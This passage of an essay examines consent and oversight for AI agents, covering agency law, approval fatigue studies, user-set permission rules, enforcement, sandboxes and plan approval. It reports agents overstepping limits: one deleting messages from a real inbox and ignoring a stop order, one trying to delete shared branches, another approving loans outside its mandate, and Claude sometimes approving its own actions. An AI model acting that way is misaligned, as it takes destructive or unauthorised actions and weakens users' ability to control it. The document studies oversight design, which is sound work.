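Agency law allows instructions to be incomplete. The agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants, and the agent's authority extends to acts that are necessary or incidental to the principal's aims. In some circumstances the agent must ask for clarification. Kolt concludes that authority is a continuing process of interpretation rather than a fixed mandate. Kolt also notes that principals sometimes leave instructions vague on purpose, because the agent will know more when it is time to act, and that every question the agent asks reduces the benefit of delegating.

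By this standard, "sort out the trip" probably authorises the assistant to buy a ticket at an ordinary price, because the trip cannot happen without one, but not a first-class seat at ten times the price. Cancelling a non-refundable hotel room is neither necessary nor incidental to the trip, as it saves nothing. Sending passport details may be incidental to issuing a ticket, but a sensible human agent would first check that the recipient was a real travel agency.

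A user who connects an email account makes it possible for the assistant to write to anyone, but does not authorise it to do so. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's observation that people entrusted with a power are allowed to use it for fewer purposes than they could.

### Who is bound, and who answers for it

Under US law, a purchase can bind a user who never saw it. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on electronic contracts. The Minnesota Legislature's *325L.14 Automated Transactions* lets two parties' "electronic agents" form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed the programs' actions or the resulting terms. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7014. Automated transaction contracts* has the same rule and leaves the contract's terms to whatever law would normally apply.

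The user therefore could not avoid paying for the new ticket merely by showing that they had never looked at it. However, the rule is only that such a contract *may* be formed, so an assistant's purchase does not necessarily bind its user. The rule also does not settle what happens when the assistant ignores a price limit.

The statutes also cover contracts between an individual and a program. A contract can arise when the individual does something they are free to refuse to do, and knows or has reason to know that it will lead the program to complete the transaction. These conditions resemble voluntariness and understanding, but the standard is much lower because a person can have "reason to know" something without understanding it. A hurried click can therefore create a valid contract without being an informed authorisation.

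The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells companies that they are responsible for an AI agent's dealings with customers just as they are for an employee's, even if another firm designed or supplied the agent. A company that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. If the airline's own AI agent had misled the user about the free rebooking when offering the refund, the airline would be responsible.

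The guidance may also help users against the companies that provide assistants. One of its examples is a service whose AI agent finds deals for customers. The Competition and Markets Authority expects the results to match what the customer asked for and the company to disclose any links with suppliers. The guidance does not address whether consumers must honour purchases their assistants made against instructions.

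This exposes the user to blame. Mukherjee and Chang borrow the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an automated system they barely controlled. A log full of approvals could make that more likely. Solove warns that express consent can embolden companies, because it gives them a documented "yes" to point to even when people clicked only to close a pop-up. Jenkins and colleagues hold that effective oversight requires both the power to intervene and enough information to understand the situation. A user who approved the refund without learning about the rebooking had the power but not the information.

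### The comparison with a human assistant

The strongest objection to these concerns about consent is that people have always delegated without foreseeing each act. A manager who asks a secretary to arrange a trip does not know whom the secretary will phone. Nobody thinks this makes the manager's consent defective, because the manager has agreed to let the secretary use judgement within a familiar role.

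The objection is correct that a user can validly delegate without foreseeing every action. But the manager's broad consent is reasonable partly because of the circumstances in which it is given, and only some of those circumstances apply to an AI assistant.

Shared norms carry over best from human agents to AI assistants. A secretary knows without being told not to give a passport to a stranger, and agency law relies on such knowledge when it requires agents to make reasonable inferences. Language models have learned a great deal about ordinary expectations from human writing, but they apply it less dependably than people do. For example, the agent that was asked to "clean up" tried to delete shared branches. A manager also gets to know a secretary over months or years, whereas a provider can replace the model behind an assistant overnight.

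The duty of loyalty applies less well to AI agents. An agent must not secretly profit from the principal's transactions, act for the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's confidential information for someone else's purposes. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. The larger concern is that profit-making companies build them. An assistant might favour hotels that pay its provider a commission, and the user might never find out. Kolt's suggestions include a presumption of disloyalty, under which an AI agent would have to explain how its actions served the user.

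By law, a human agent can usually appoint a subagent only if the principal appears to consent, or in an emergency when the agent and principal cannot communicate. AI agents, however, can start subagents routinely.

Liability is the safeguard that carries over least from a human secretary to an AI assistant. A secretary who gives away a passport scan may lose the job or face a lawsuit, and knows this beforehand. Software has no salary or reputation to lose, so any penalty must fall on the user, the provider or another company. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Speed matters even for one small task, because a secretary might spend an afternoon on the trip and phone the manager twice, while an assistant could finish all ten actions before the user reaches the front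 of the queue.

A user can therefore reasonably give an AI assistant some discretion without foreseeing its actions, but less than they would give a trusted secretary. How much less depends on how far providers and the law make up for the assistant's lack of loyalty and liability.

### Three ways to respond

One response is to ask for more specific consent. An approval request could specify the recipient, the document and the purpose, which a bare "yes" can leave unclear. For highly sensitive decisions, Jenkins and colleagues suggest requiring authentication, such as a password, instead of a yes-or-no prompt. But they expect that asking about every decision would fail, as it did with cookie banners, which people learned to click away. Solove makes the same objection to express consent in privacy law, where thousands of organisations ask each person for permission. Specific consent works best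 for the few actions where an error would be serious.

Another approach is to treat consent as continuing and revisable, much as Kolt describes authority. The user agrees to a general direction, the assistant reports as it goes, and either can reopen the question. Jenkins and colleagues describe a version in which the assistant learns what the user wants and asks only when it departs from the expected path, though they consider where to set the threshold an open question. This approach allows for users learning what they want as the work proceeds, but it depends on the user being available and on actions that can still be changed. It suits a held seat or a draft email to the client, but not the passport scan, which can't be taken back once sent.

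The third response relies less on consent and more on duties and fixed boundaries. Solove would treat most consent to data use as a weak and limited licence, and would place four duties on the companies that obtain it:

- to obtain consent in a way that fits the risk, without trickery
- not to thwart people's reasonable expectations
- to put people's interests before their own
- not to create unreasonable risks

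If these duties applied to assistants, a provider could not defend the refund merely by showing that the user said "yes". Jenkins and colleagues describe a technical counterpart, in which developers hard-code gates around certain actions and leave the rest of the agent's reasoning flexible. Both approaches protect users who are tired, rushed or misinformed.

Duties have a weakness, which is that someone other than the user sets the limits, while people differ in what they are willing to trade. A traveller who badly needs to reach a meeting may gladly risk using a little-known travel agent. For this reason, Solove does not want to abandon consent. Duties also need someone to enforce them, and US law has been moving towards consent instead. *Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen, 2026) documents this growing reliance on consent throughout the legal system, despite growing doubts about whether consent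 can do what the law requires of it.

On balance, duties and boundaries should probably come first, because they still work when the user is not paying attention. Within them, revisable consent is enough for actions the user can still undo, while other actions justify interrupting the user for specific consent. In the flight example, the assistant could hold a seat based on the original request, but before accepting the refund it would have to explain that the user would lose the free rebooking. It would also have to establish who the travel agent was before even asking about the passport, since the user in the queue has no good way to find out.

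## How people respond to repeated approval requests

Asking for specific consent protects users only if they read the request before answering. As requests accumulate, approval fatigue makes users less likely to read them. In the largest experiment so far, most people approved a dangerous command. The reason is less clear, and it affects what a designer should change.

### Habituation and rare dangers

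*Habituation* means responding less and less to something that keeps happening without consequence, as people who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains. A user who sees the same approval box again and again learns that clicking "Allow" lets the assistant continue and that nothing bad seems to follow. Eventually the user may click without reading. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that permissions had been a real concern at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring".

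*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a study of habituation in AI code review, mentions two related effects from older research. People get worse at monitoring something the longer they do it (*vigilance decrement*), and they respond less to an alarm after repeated false ones (the *cry-wolf effect*). Approval requests are likely to cause both, because the user has to keep watching for danger while nearly every request is in effect a false alarm.

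Users also gain little from reading every request carefully when few are harmful. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and each takes 15 seconds to read properly, a user would spend more than four hours reading, on average, for each harmful request they found. They notice this delay immediately, but they may not discover a wrong approval for weeks, or ever, if it only gave a stranger a copy of a password.

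### Earlier evidence from dialogs and warnings

Researchers studied this problem long before AI assistants existed. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed variants of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording made people less likely to consent, as did buttons that made clear the choice was voluntary. Böhme and Köpsell proposed that software licence agreements had taught people to accept anything that looked like one, so a dialog that looked different broke the habit.

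*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied phones that listed an app's permissions once, just before installation. The researchers surveyed 308 people online and watched 25 others install apps. In both groups, about 17% looked at the permissions. Some of the rest had looked in the past, and three of them volunteered that they had stopped reading the list. Comprehension was also low, with only 3% of survey respondents correctly answering all three questions about what the permissions meant.

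People do heed some warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded responses to more than 25 million browser warnings. Firefox users clicked through fewer than one in ten warnings about malicious or phishing sites. Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of warnings about a site's security certificate, which is meant to prove the site's identity. Nearly all the warnings about malicious sites were correct, while certificate warnings often resulted from harmless mistakes by a site's operator.

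Chrome users clicked through the most common certificate error more often (81.8%, against 57.4% for expired certificates) and faster. Akhawe and Felt took this as a sign of warning fatigue, but noted that clicking through a false alarm can be rational. The warnings differed in design as well as accuracy, so accuracy may not explain the whole gap. Still, the results suggest that people can keep paying attention to a warning that is usually right.

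### Anthropic's experiment with planted commands

A coding agent may ask for approval dozens of times in one session, far more often than a browser shows warnings. The most direct evidence about agents comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Through a research vendor, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

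Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused to approve the dangerous commands. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reported how often only the tester or only the reviewer caught the danger, and the remaining figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
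| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' refusals to the automated reviewer's would thus have stopped only six more commands.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The automated reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic does not report whether it placed the commands at random. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

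The starting rate is arguably more striking than the decline. More than four in five testers approved a dangerous command early in the session, before they could have grown very tired of the requests. They may have brought the habit from earlier work, or fatigue may be only part of the explanation.

The experiment has other limits. The testers were not protecting their own code, and could reasonably assume that a test environment contained nothing anyone would miss. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier laboratory study of browser warnings in which more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task. Anthropic's testers had both reasons, so people guarding their own files would probably refuse more than 13.6%. However, the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more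 careful than usual.

Each participant saw only one planted command, so the experiment also cannot show whether a few people catch nearly everything or everyone catches a little. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and it used the results to justify making automated review the default for most individual and team plans. The developer Simon Willison (2026), commenting on *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour. But he pointed out that the automated reviewer still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about planted instructions.

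A smaller experiment found people much more willing to refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. In one group, 34 participants approved or refused each of 18 actions, described in plain language. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overeager. Participants refused 59.6% of the overeager actions and approved 94.1% of the required ones.

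They also approved some overeager actions far more often than others. Most (88%) approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which is hard to object to, but only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. About a third approved each of the other five, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

Several differences could explain the higher refusal rate. Yan's participants read ordinary sentences instead of commands, answered only 18 requests, and saw overeager actions in more than a third of them, any of which could have kept them alert. They also judged a different kind of action, such as buying a $25 lounge pass rather than running a dangerous command. Together, the two experiments show that refusal rates depend heavily on the circumstances, so the 13.6% rate does not apply to human reviewers in every setting.

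### How users answer and avoid requests in practice

Anthropic also reported that in ordinary use of Claude Code, users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

Many had also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, without asking. Some of these rules were extremely broad:

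- 5% allowed any shell command at all.
- Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. This amounts to nearly the same thing, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

The wording doesn't make clear whether these two percentages are of all active users or only those with a rule. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

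The 97% figure therefore covers only the requests that users still saw. It leaves out users who have turned off the checks and so, in effect, approve everything.

People who skip approval requests often know the risk. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents and files and found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of them. Some users had turned on a mode that allows every action because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

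Others read requests selectively. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% said they skimmed requests, 31.8% checked the file a request named, and 25.2% focused on the command or title. Most (76.6%) looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. This makes sense if the danger shows in the parts people check. Respondents were also describing their own behaviour, and probably overstated how careful they were.

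The best evidence on behaviour over months comes from code review, in which a person decides whether to accept a finished change to a program. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents. Together they made 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

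In the same projects, the approval rate for changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient in general. The agents' changes did not get smaller either. Yu and colleagues consider habituation under a growing workload the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality, and reviewers would have been right to approve more if the agents had improved. The drop in comments is also weaker evidence of inattention than it looks, because reviewers often comment to ask for changes and have less to write when they approve more. Contrary to the trend, 28% of reviewers became less approving.

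### What an approval rate can show

Many users may be approving requests reflexively, as Anthropic suggests based on an approval rate of 97%, but the rate alone is not enough to establish this. If 1% of requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer who refuses only those approves 99%.

More generally, let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful requests the user refuses (the catch rate), and *f* the share of harmless requests the user refuses. Then:

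approval rate = 1 − *hc* − (1 − *h*)*f*

A product's logs show the approval rate but none of the three quantities on the right, so very different users can have the same approval rate. The table lists five hypothetical users who each answer 10,000 requests, 100 of which are harmful. Two of these users have the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment.

| User | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate | Harmful requests approved |
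|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 100 | 0 | 99% | 0 |
| Catches 13.6%, refuses nothing else | 14 | 0 | 99.9% | 86 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| Catches everything, sometimes prefers another approach | 100 | 200 | 97% | 0 |
| Catches 13.6%, often prefers another approach | 14 | 286 | 97% | 86 |

The perfect reviewer's approval rate is only one percentage point lower than that of the user who approves everything. The last two users both approve 97% of requests, the rate Anthropic observed, but one stops every harmful request while the other approves 86 out of 100 harmful requests. People refuse harmless requests for many good reasons, such as wanting the agent to edit a different file.

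Users sometimes reject plans, which is evidence that they don't simply accept whatever appears on the screen. They reject individual actions less often, but this doesn't establish that they review those requests less carefully. A plan contains many choices the user might want to revise, whereas a request to list a folder leaves little to disagree with, so even an attentive user would reject more plans than individual actions.

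Changes over time are just as ambiguous. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93% for Claude Code. A rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users had stopped reading, that the agent had started making better requests, or that different people were using it.

To tell attentive users from inattentive ones, a researcher has to know which requests were harmful. Nobody labels requests in ordinary use, so the researcher usually has to plant harmful ones. The researcher also has to check responses to harmless requests, because someone who refused everything would also refuse every harmful request. Yan reported the rates for both kinds of request, and they show that participants distinguished between them. Anthropic reported only the responses to dangerous commands.

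### Carelessness, trust and confusion

Users might approve harmful requests because they have stopped paying attention, have good reason to trust the agent, or cannot tell what a request means.

The best evidence for carelessness is the fall in refusals during Anthropic's sessions. Commands presumably did not become harder to understand after the fiftieth prompt, so difficulty alone cannot explain the drop. If people's attention runs out, a product should request approval less often and only for actions that matter. For teams that review code, Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person check long runs of approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline, so products should also be careful about learning from them. Turning such approvals into a standing permission could make poor decisions permanent.

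Much of the same behaviour could be reasonable trust. Someone who has seen hundreds of harmless requests has evidence that the next one will be harmless, and on the earlier assumption of four hours' reading per harmful request, checking them all would often not be worth the time. But an agent with a spotless record can still encounter planted instructions in the next web page it opens. Urging trusting users to be more careful is unlikely to work for long, because most of their extra effort would turn up nothing. A better response is to remove the harmless requests, so that the rest more often deserve the user's attention, as browser warnings about malicious sites did.

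Neither explanation covers a user who reads a request carefully and still cannot judge it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of "python3 setup.py", a short command that looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the paper's 290 reports.

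Confusion might help explain why Anthropic's testers missed so much even early in a session, and why Yan's participants, who read plain descriptions, did better. But the testers were doing coding work, and Anthropic describes the planted commands as clearly dangerous, so the testers may have been able to understand them. Where confusion is the problem, asking less often will not solve it, because a rested user would approve the same command. The product has to explain what the action will do, or leave the decision to a person or system better able to judge it.

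No experiment has yet separated the three explanations. An experiment could do so by independently varying the wording of requests, the share that are harmful, and the position of the planted ones. Each explanation is probably true of some users and some requests, and the trip with the cancelled flight has examples of more than one. Anyone can understand a request to send a passport scan to a travel agent, so a user who approves it without thinking would have benefited from answering fewer requests beforehand. But the refund request that doesn't mention the free rebooking would mislead even a user who reads every word.

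## Setting limits before the work begins

A user can avoid many approval requests by setting some rules before the work starts. Suppose the traveller with the cancelled flight sets four. The assistant may search and place free holds, may spend up to 400 euros on a ticket, may share the passport only with airlines, and may never cancel a booking or delete an email. If the ticket costs less than 400 euros, these rules cover seven of the assistant's ten actions, and it has to ask only about the refund, the client meeting and the email to the client.

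For a rule like this to protect anyone, the user must state it, the system must turn it into a form precise enough to check, and some mechanism must enforce it at each tool call. It can fail at any of these stages.

### Stating the rule

The instruction "Spend up to 400 euros and share my passport only with airlines" is less clear than it sounds. The 400 euros could apply to each payment or to the whole trip, with or without fees. The passport clause excludes the travel agent, who may be the only seller with a seat left. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, use almost the same example. A product that sent passport details only to recognised airlines would frustrate customers of a specialist booking service, and would still share too much for people who never want to share theirs. They conclude that users need to set such rules for themselves.

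However, many users put off deciding what to allow when they have the option. In Yan's experiment, one group of 35 people set rules before supervising the simulated day of email, travel and errands. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the assistant still interrupted them 10.9 times on average, compared with 18 times for the group that approved every action. Including the time spent setting rules, they did not reliably save time.

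They also stopped a smaller share of overeager actions than people who judged every action separately, by about 20 percentage points. Of the 148 overeager actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the dangerous cases, but the study cannot show why they approved so many actions. Yan recruited part of this group later, without random assignment, but the gap was similar among the participants assigned at random.

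People were reluctant to commit partly because the categories were broad. A "never" rule for spending would have stopped the airport ride that the day's tasks required. Every attempt to read private information that day was overeager, so a "never" rule there would not have blocked anything the tasks required. But people could not have known this when they set the rule, and only 10 of the 35 chose "never". Yan suggests showing users examples of what a rule would cover, and proposing narrower rules as patterns emerge, such as allowing messages to a recipient the user keeps approving.

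### Making the rule precise

Software cannot check whether a recipient is an "airline" until someone supplies a list or a test. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), a research system that controls what agents can access, can use a language model for this translation. The user writes something like "grant access to calendar for July", the system proposes a formal permission, and the user can correct it before it takes effect. For the trip, the result might be:

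- Allow payments for air travel while the total for this trip, including fees, is at most 400 euros.
- Allow passport data to go to the airlines on this list.
- Block every other use of passport data.

The translation includes choices the user did not make, such as counting fees and leaving a small airline off the list. The user has to read the translation to notice them, which again takes attention, but only once. A precise rule can also cover far more than its author intended, as with the Claude Code users who allowed any Python program to run.

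Yan tested a different kind of translation, in which a language model reads a tool's name, description and inputs and assigns it to categories. A rule about spending can then apply to any tool that spends money. On 120 human-labeled tools, many chosen because they were hard to classify, the model would have missed 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped. Referring uncertain cases to the user only reduced this to 11%, because the model was confident in most of its mistakes. It also classified whole tools rather than individual calls, so it could not distinguish an email to an airline from an email to anyone else.

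Rules can also interact. In *AC4A*, if a user grants two overlapping permissions and later removes one, the assistant may still have the same access through the other.

### Enforcing the rule at each tool call

The simplest method is to put the rule in the assistant's instructions, but nothing forces the model to follow it. Yan cites the case of a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

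A stronger method is to put an ordinary program between the model and its tools to refuse any call that breaks the rule. The model cannot persuade this program to make an exception, but the program can check only the information it receives. In an experiment in *Janus* (2026), a model approved loans under a fixed mandate. The model obeyed the limit when its instructions stated it. Without that instruction, it approved six loans outside the mandate in the corrected version of the test, and a fixed check refused all six. The researchers then replaced the model with a stand-in that approved everything. The check refused every loan whose declared amount was over the limit, but let through seven whose declared amount was lower than the amount requested.

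A 400-euro limit has the same weakness if the program checks the price the assistant reports rather than the amount the seller charges. A limit on single payments also allows a *cumulative violation*, in which steps that each look permitted together produce a forbidden result. For example, two 300-euro tickets would pass unless the program kept a running total.

The passport clause is harder to enforce than the price limit. A program can compare an email address with a list of airlines and block an attached scan, but the assistant might instead type the passport number into a web form or the text of a message.

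### What existing systems achieve

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems, mostly from academic papers, that let users have their own permissions. They identified three common aims:

- **Little user effort.** Twelve systems pursue this, usually by accepting rules in ordinary language or by predicting them.
- **Formally defined rules.** Eleven use a notation with an exact meaning, such as labels that mark data as private and determine where it may go.
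- **Enforcement that does not depend on a model's judgement.** Twelve leave the check to ordinary code or to the user.

No system fully achieves all three aims. Of the twelve that reduce user effort, five also keep a model's judgement out of enforcement and two also define their rules formally, but none does both. One reason may be that a plain sentence is easy to write because it omits details that a formal rule needs. Either the user has to add those details or a model has to guess them. Michael and Roesner still believe a system could combine all three aims. They consider *AC4A* one of the two closest, although it lacks a fully specified formal definition and relies on checks that each application supplies.

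Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. This is a serious gap because a standing permission can last much longer than the user's reasons for granting it.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial products in late May and early June 2026:

| Product | What they found |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | It asked before every action that had a permission setting, and users could not approve anything in advance |
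| ChatGPT, agent mode | Users could set no permissions for its remote browser, and it opened Gmail there freely |
| Claude | Under "Needs approval", it sometimes approved its own action, such as creating an email draft |
| Claude Cowork | Users could not withdraw access to a folder within the app, and old sessions kept it |
| Codex | Users could turn automated review on or off, but only for all tools at once |

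Most of these products therefore either asked constantly or relied on a model's judgement that users could not easily inspect or control.

The finding about ChatGPT's chat mode soon went out of date, because in June 2026 OpenAI began letting users choose when connected apps ask for permission. Users can now let ChatGPT read information or take low-risk actions without asking, and for some personal accounts they can choose "Always allow", according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT allows low-risk actions by default unless another setting overrides this, according to another OpenAI help page. The default reduces interruptions, but a user who keeps it accepts someone else's definition of "low-risk". On July 9 the company also launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks in which users approve important actions, according to OpenAI's release notes for business customers.

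Anthropic's products now label automated review more openly. Anthropic's *Using Cowork safely* describes an "Automatically approve" mode in which Claude checks each action before running it. The *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* describes similar modes, including one that skips all approvals, though some websites require approval for every action. Labelled modes make it clearer who is deciding, but choosing a mode does not by itself let a user withdraw access to one folder.

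### Permissions predicted from past choices

Some systems try to predict what users would allow so that users don't have to write rules. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about sharing data for tasks in areas such as travel, health and finance. The possible answers were to always share, share this time, refuse this time or always refuse.

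The researchers then built a predictor from two parts. One was a language model given the person's earlier decisions and details such as age, education and attitude to privacy. The other used the choices of people who had answered similarly, as a film recommendation service does.

| Information or requests used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No earlier decisions by the user | 66.9% |
| Decisions from 1–4 earlier tasks | 77.7% |
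| All available earlier decisions | 85.1% |
| The 25.9% of requests where the predictor was most confident | 94.4% |

A program that always answered "share" would have beaten the predictor without history, because about 69% of the decisions in the test data were to share. Even with full history, the predictor would have allowed 15.2% of the requests that users wanted to refuse. The test also covered only "always" and "never" answers. It left out cases where people wanted the assistant to ask again, which may well have been the hardest to predict.

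Accuracy varied by person and by type of data. It was only 59.1% for payment details, mostly because the predictor predicted refusals where users would have shared the data. It was 49.0% for one user, who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others.

Accuracy here means agreement with what people chose, which may not be what served them best. When participants wrongly believed a task needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A predictor that copied these choices would repeat the mistakes.

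A correct prediction of what the user would have said is not, by itself, consent. But a user can consent to the assistant acting on such predictions, for example by telling it to share meeting details whenever the user usually would. This is reasonable if the user chose the category, can see what the assistant shared, and can change the rule. Wu and colleagues similarly want uncertain cases to go to the user and users to be able to revoke permissions as their circumstances change.

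A predicted permission is harder to call consent when the prediction relies mainly on other people's choices. If the assistant sends a new user's passport to a travel agent because people of the same age and education tend to share theirs, the user has not authorised it. For data that nobody can take back, a prediction could at most inform how the product asks the user for permission.

### Sandboxes and spending caps

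The limits discussed so far require someone to describe the action or predict the user's answer. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach, so it also limits actions nobody thought of. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that runs its code and web browser in sandboxes. The browser is separate from the user's own, so the agent isn't automatically logged in to the user's accounts. Users can also list the websites the agent may visit, and the agent needs their approval to visit any others.

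A sandbox does not limit the access that users deliberately grant through it. Anthropic makes this point about Cowork, whose isolated environment protects the user's computer but does not change what Claude can do with connected accounts. An assistant in a perfect sandbox could still email a passport scan if the user had connected an email account.

A spending cap can be similarly robust if the bank or card issuer enforces it. A prepaid card with 400 euros on it limits total spending to that amount, even if the assistant misreports a price, makes a mistake or follows planted instructions. But the cap doesn't prevent losses that involve no payment. If the assistant cancelled the non-refundable hotel room and gave up the free rebooking, the traveller would lose money without any charge to the card.

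ChatGPT Wallet, introduced on November 13, 2026, instead requires the user to approve each purchase. According to OpenAI's release notes, the user reviews the seller, items, total and card, then authorises the payment with a method such as a face scan. The agent receives a substitute payment credential, not the real card details. Approval can catch an unwanted purchase that a spending cap would allow, but only if the user checks what they are authorising.

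### Approving a plan

Unlike standing permissions, which apply to many tasks, *plan approval* has the user review the assistant's intended steps for a single task before it carries them out. In Magentic-UI, the agent asks a question if the request seems unclear, then displays a numbered list of steps in ordinary language, each with a title and details. The user can edit the list directly, describe changes in a message or ask for a new plan. The agent starts work only after the user accepts the plan.

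Reviewing an agent's plan before it starts helps most when the user knows something the agent does not. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of buying a laptop charger. The agent might sensibly plan to search Amazon, but a user who knows that only Microsoft sells the official charger can correct the plan before the agent wastes time. In their study of 12 people, participants often edited plans to add personal preferences, but some found the plans wordy, and three said the agent had not incorporated their changes.

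*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether involvement in planning also makes people trust the right plans. The study assigned 248 people to four groups: one could edit the plan, one could supervise each step of its execution, one could do both and one could do neither. Everyone worked on the same six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. GPT-3.5-turbo powered the agent, and three of its six plans were flawed.

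The researchers counted trust as well placed if a participant trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. All four groups scored about 50%, and being able to edit plans brought no overall improvement. Someone who trusted every original plan would have scored the same. Among participants who could not edit, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan, and 81% to 97% trusted each correct one.

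The edits lowered the average quality of the three correct plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale. They improved only one flawed plan, for two currency transactions, from 2.0 to about 2.4 at best. The agent had put both transactions into one step, although it could carry out only one action per step. Participants had a tutorial on this rule, but ordinary users would have little reason to know it.

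The measure of trust may also be too strict. He et al. asked participants whether the plan could produce a correct outcome. The credit card plan counted as flawed, but it led to the correct result 78% of the time when nobody intervened, so participants had some reason to trust it. The model in the study is also very old now. Better models should write fewer bad plans, but people may then become even less likely to spot the remaining ones. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, but that figure doesn't show whether they reject the bad ones.

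A good plan did not guarantee good execution either. For a trip to Japan, the agent's plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. A user who approves the step "choose a suitable itinerary" does not yet know which itinerary the agent will choose. Only 6% of runs succeeded without user involvement, and 3% when users could edit the plan but not supervise its execution, compared with between 22% and 23% when they could supervise the steps.

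### When the plan has to change

The assistant will sometimes find something during the work that forces it to depart from the approved plan. Magentic-UI repeatedly checks whether the current plan still works. If not, it writes a new one and asks the user to approve it. This keeps the approval up to date, but can become tiresome. Three of the 12 participants in Mozannar and colleagues' study thought it excessive to request a change and then have to approve the resulting plan. Three also wanted changes to be easier to see.

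If the assistant continues without asking, the user's approval may no longer apply to what it is doing. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems keep the same limits when an agent changes its plan. A new plan would then not give the agent new access or a larger budget.

Such boundaries are necessary but may not capture why the user accepted the plan. Suppose the traveller approves a plan to find a flight tonight, buy a ticket for up to 400 euros and update the calendar. The assistant finds no seats tonight, but it finds one tomorrow afternoon for 380 euros. Buying it would break no rule about money or passports, but the traveller would miss the meeting they were travelling to attend.

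The approved plan should therefore also record the conditions that make it worth carrying out, in this case arriving before tomorrow morning's meeting. The assistant could then switch to a night train within the budget without asking, but would have to check with the user before buying a seat on a train tomorrow afternoon.

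## Deciding when to ask

Rules and approved plans don't cover every action. For the rest, the assistant must either ask the user or decide by itself. Asking every time would bring back approval fatigue, so the assistant needs a way to tell which questions are worth an interruption.

### Act, ask or do nothing

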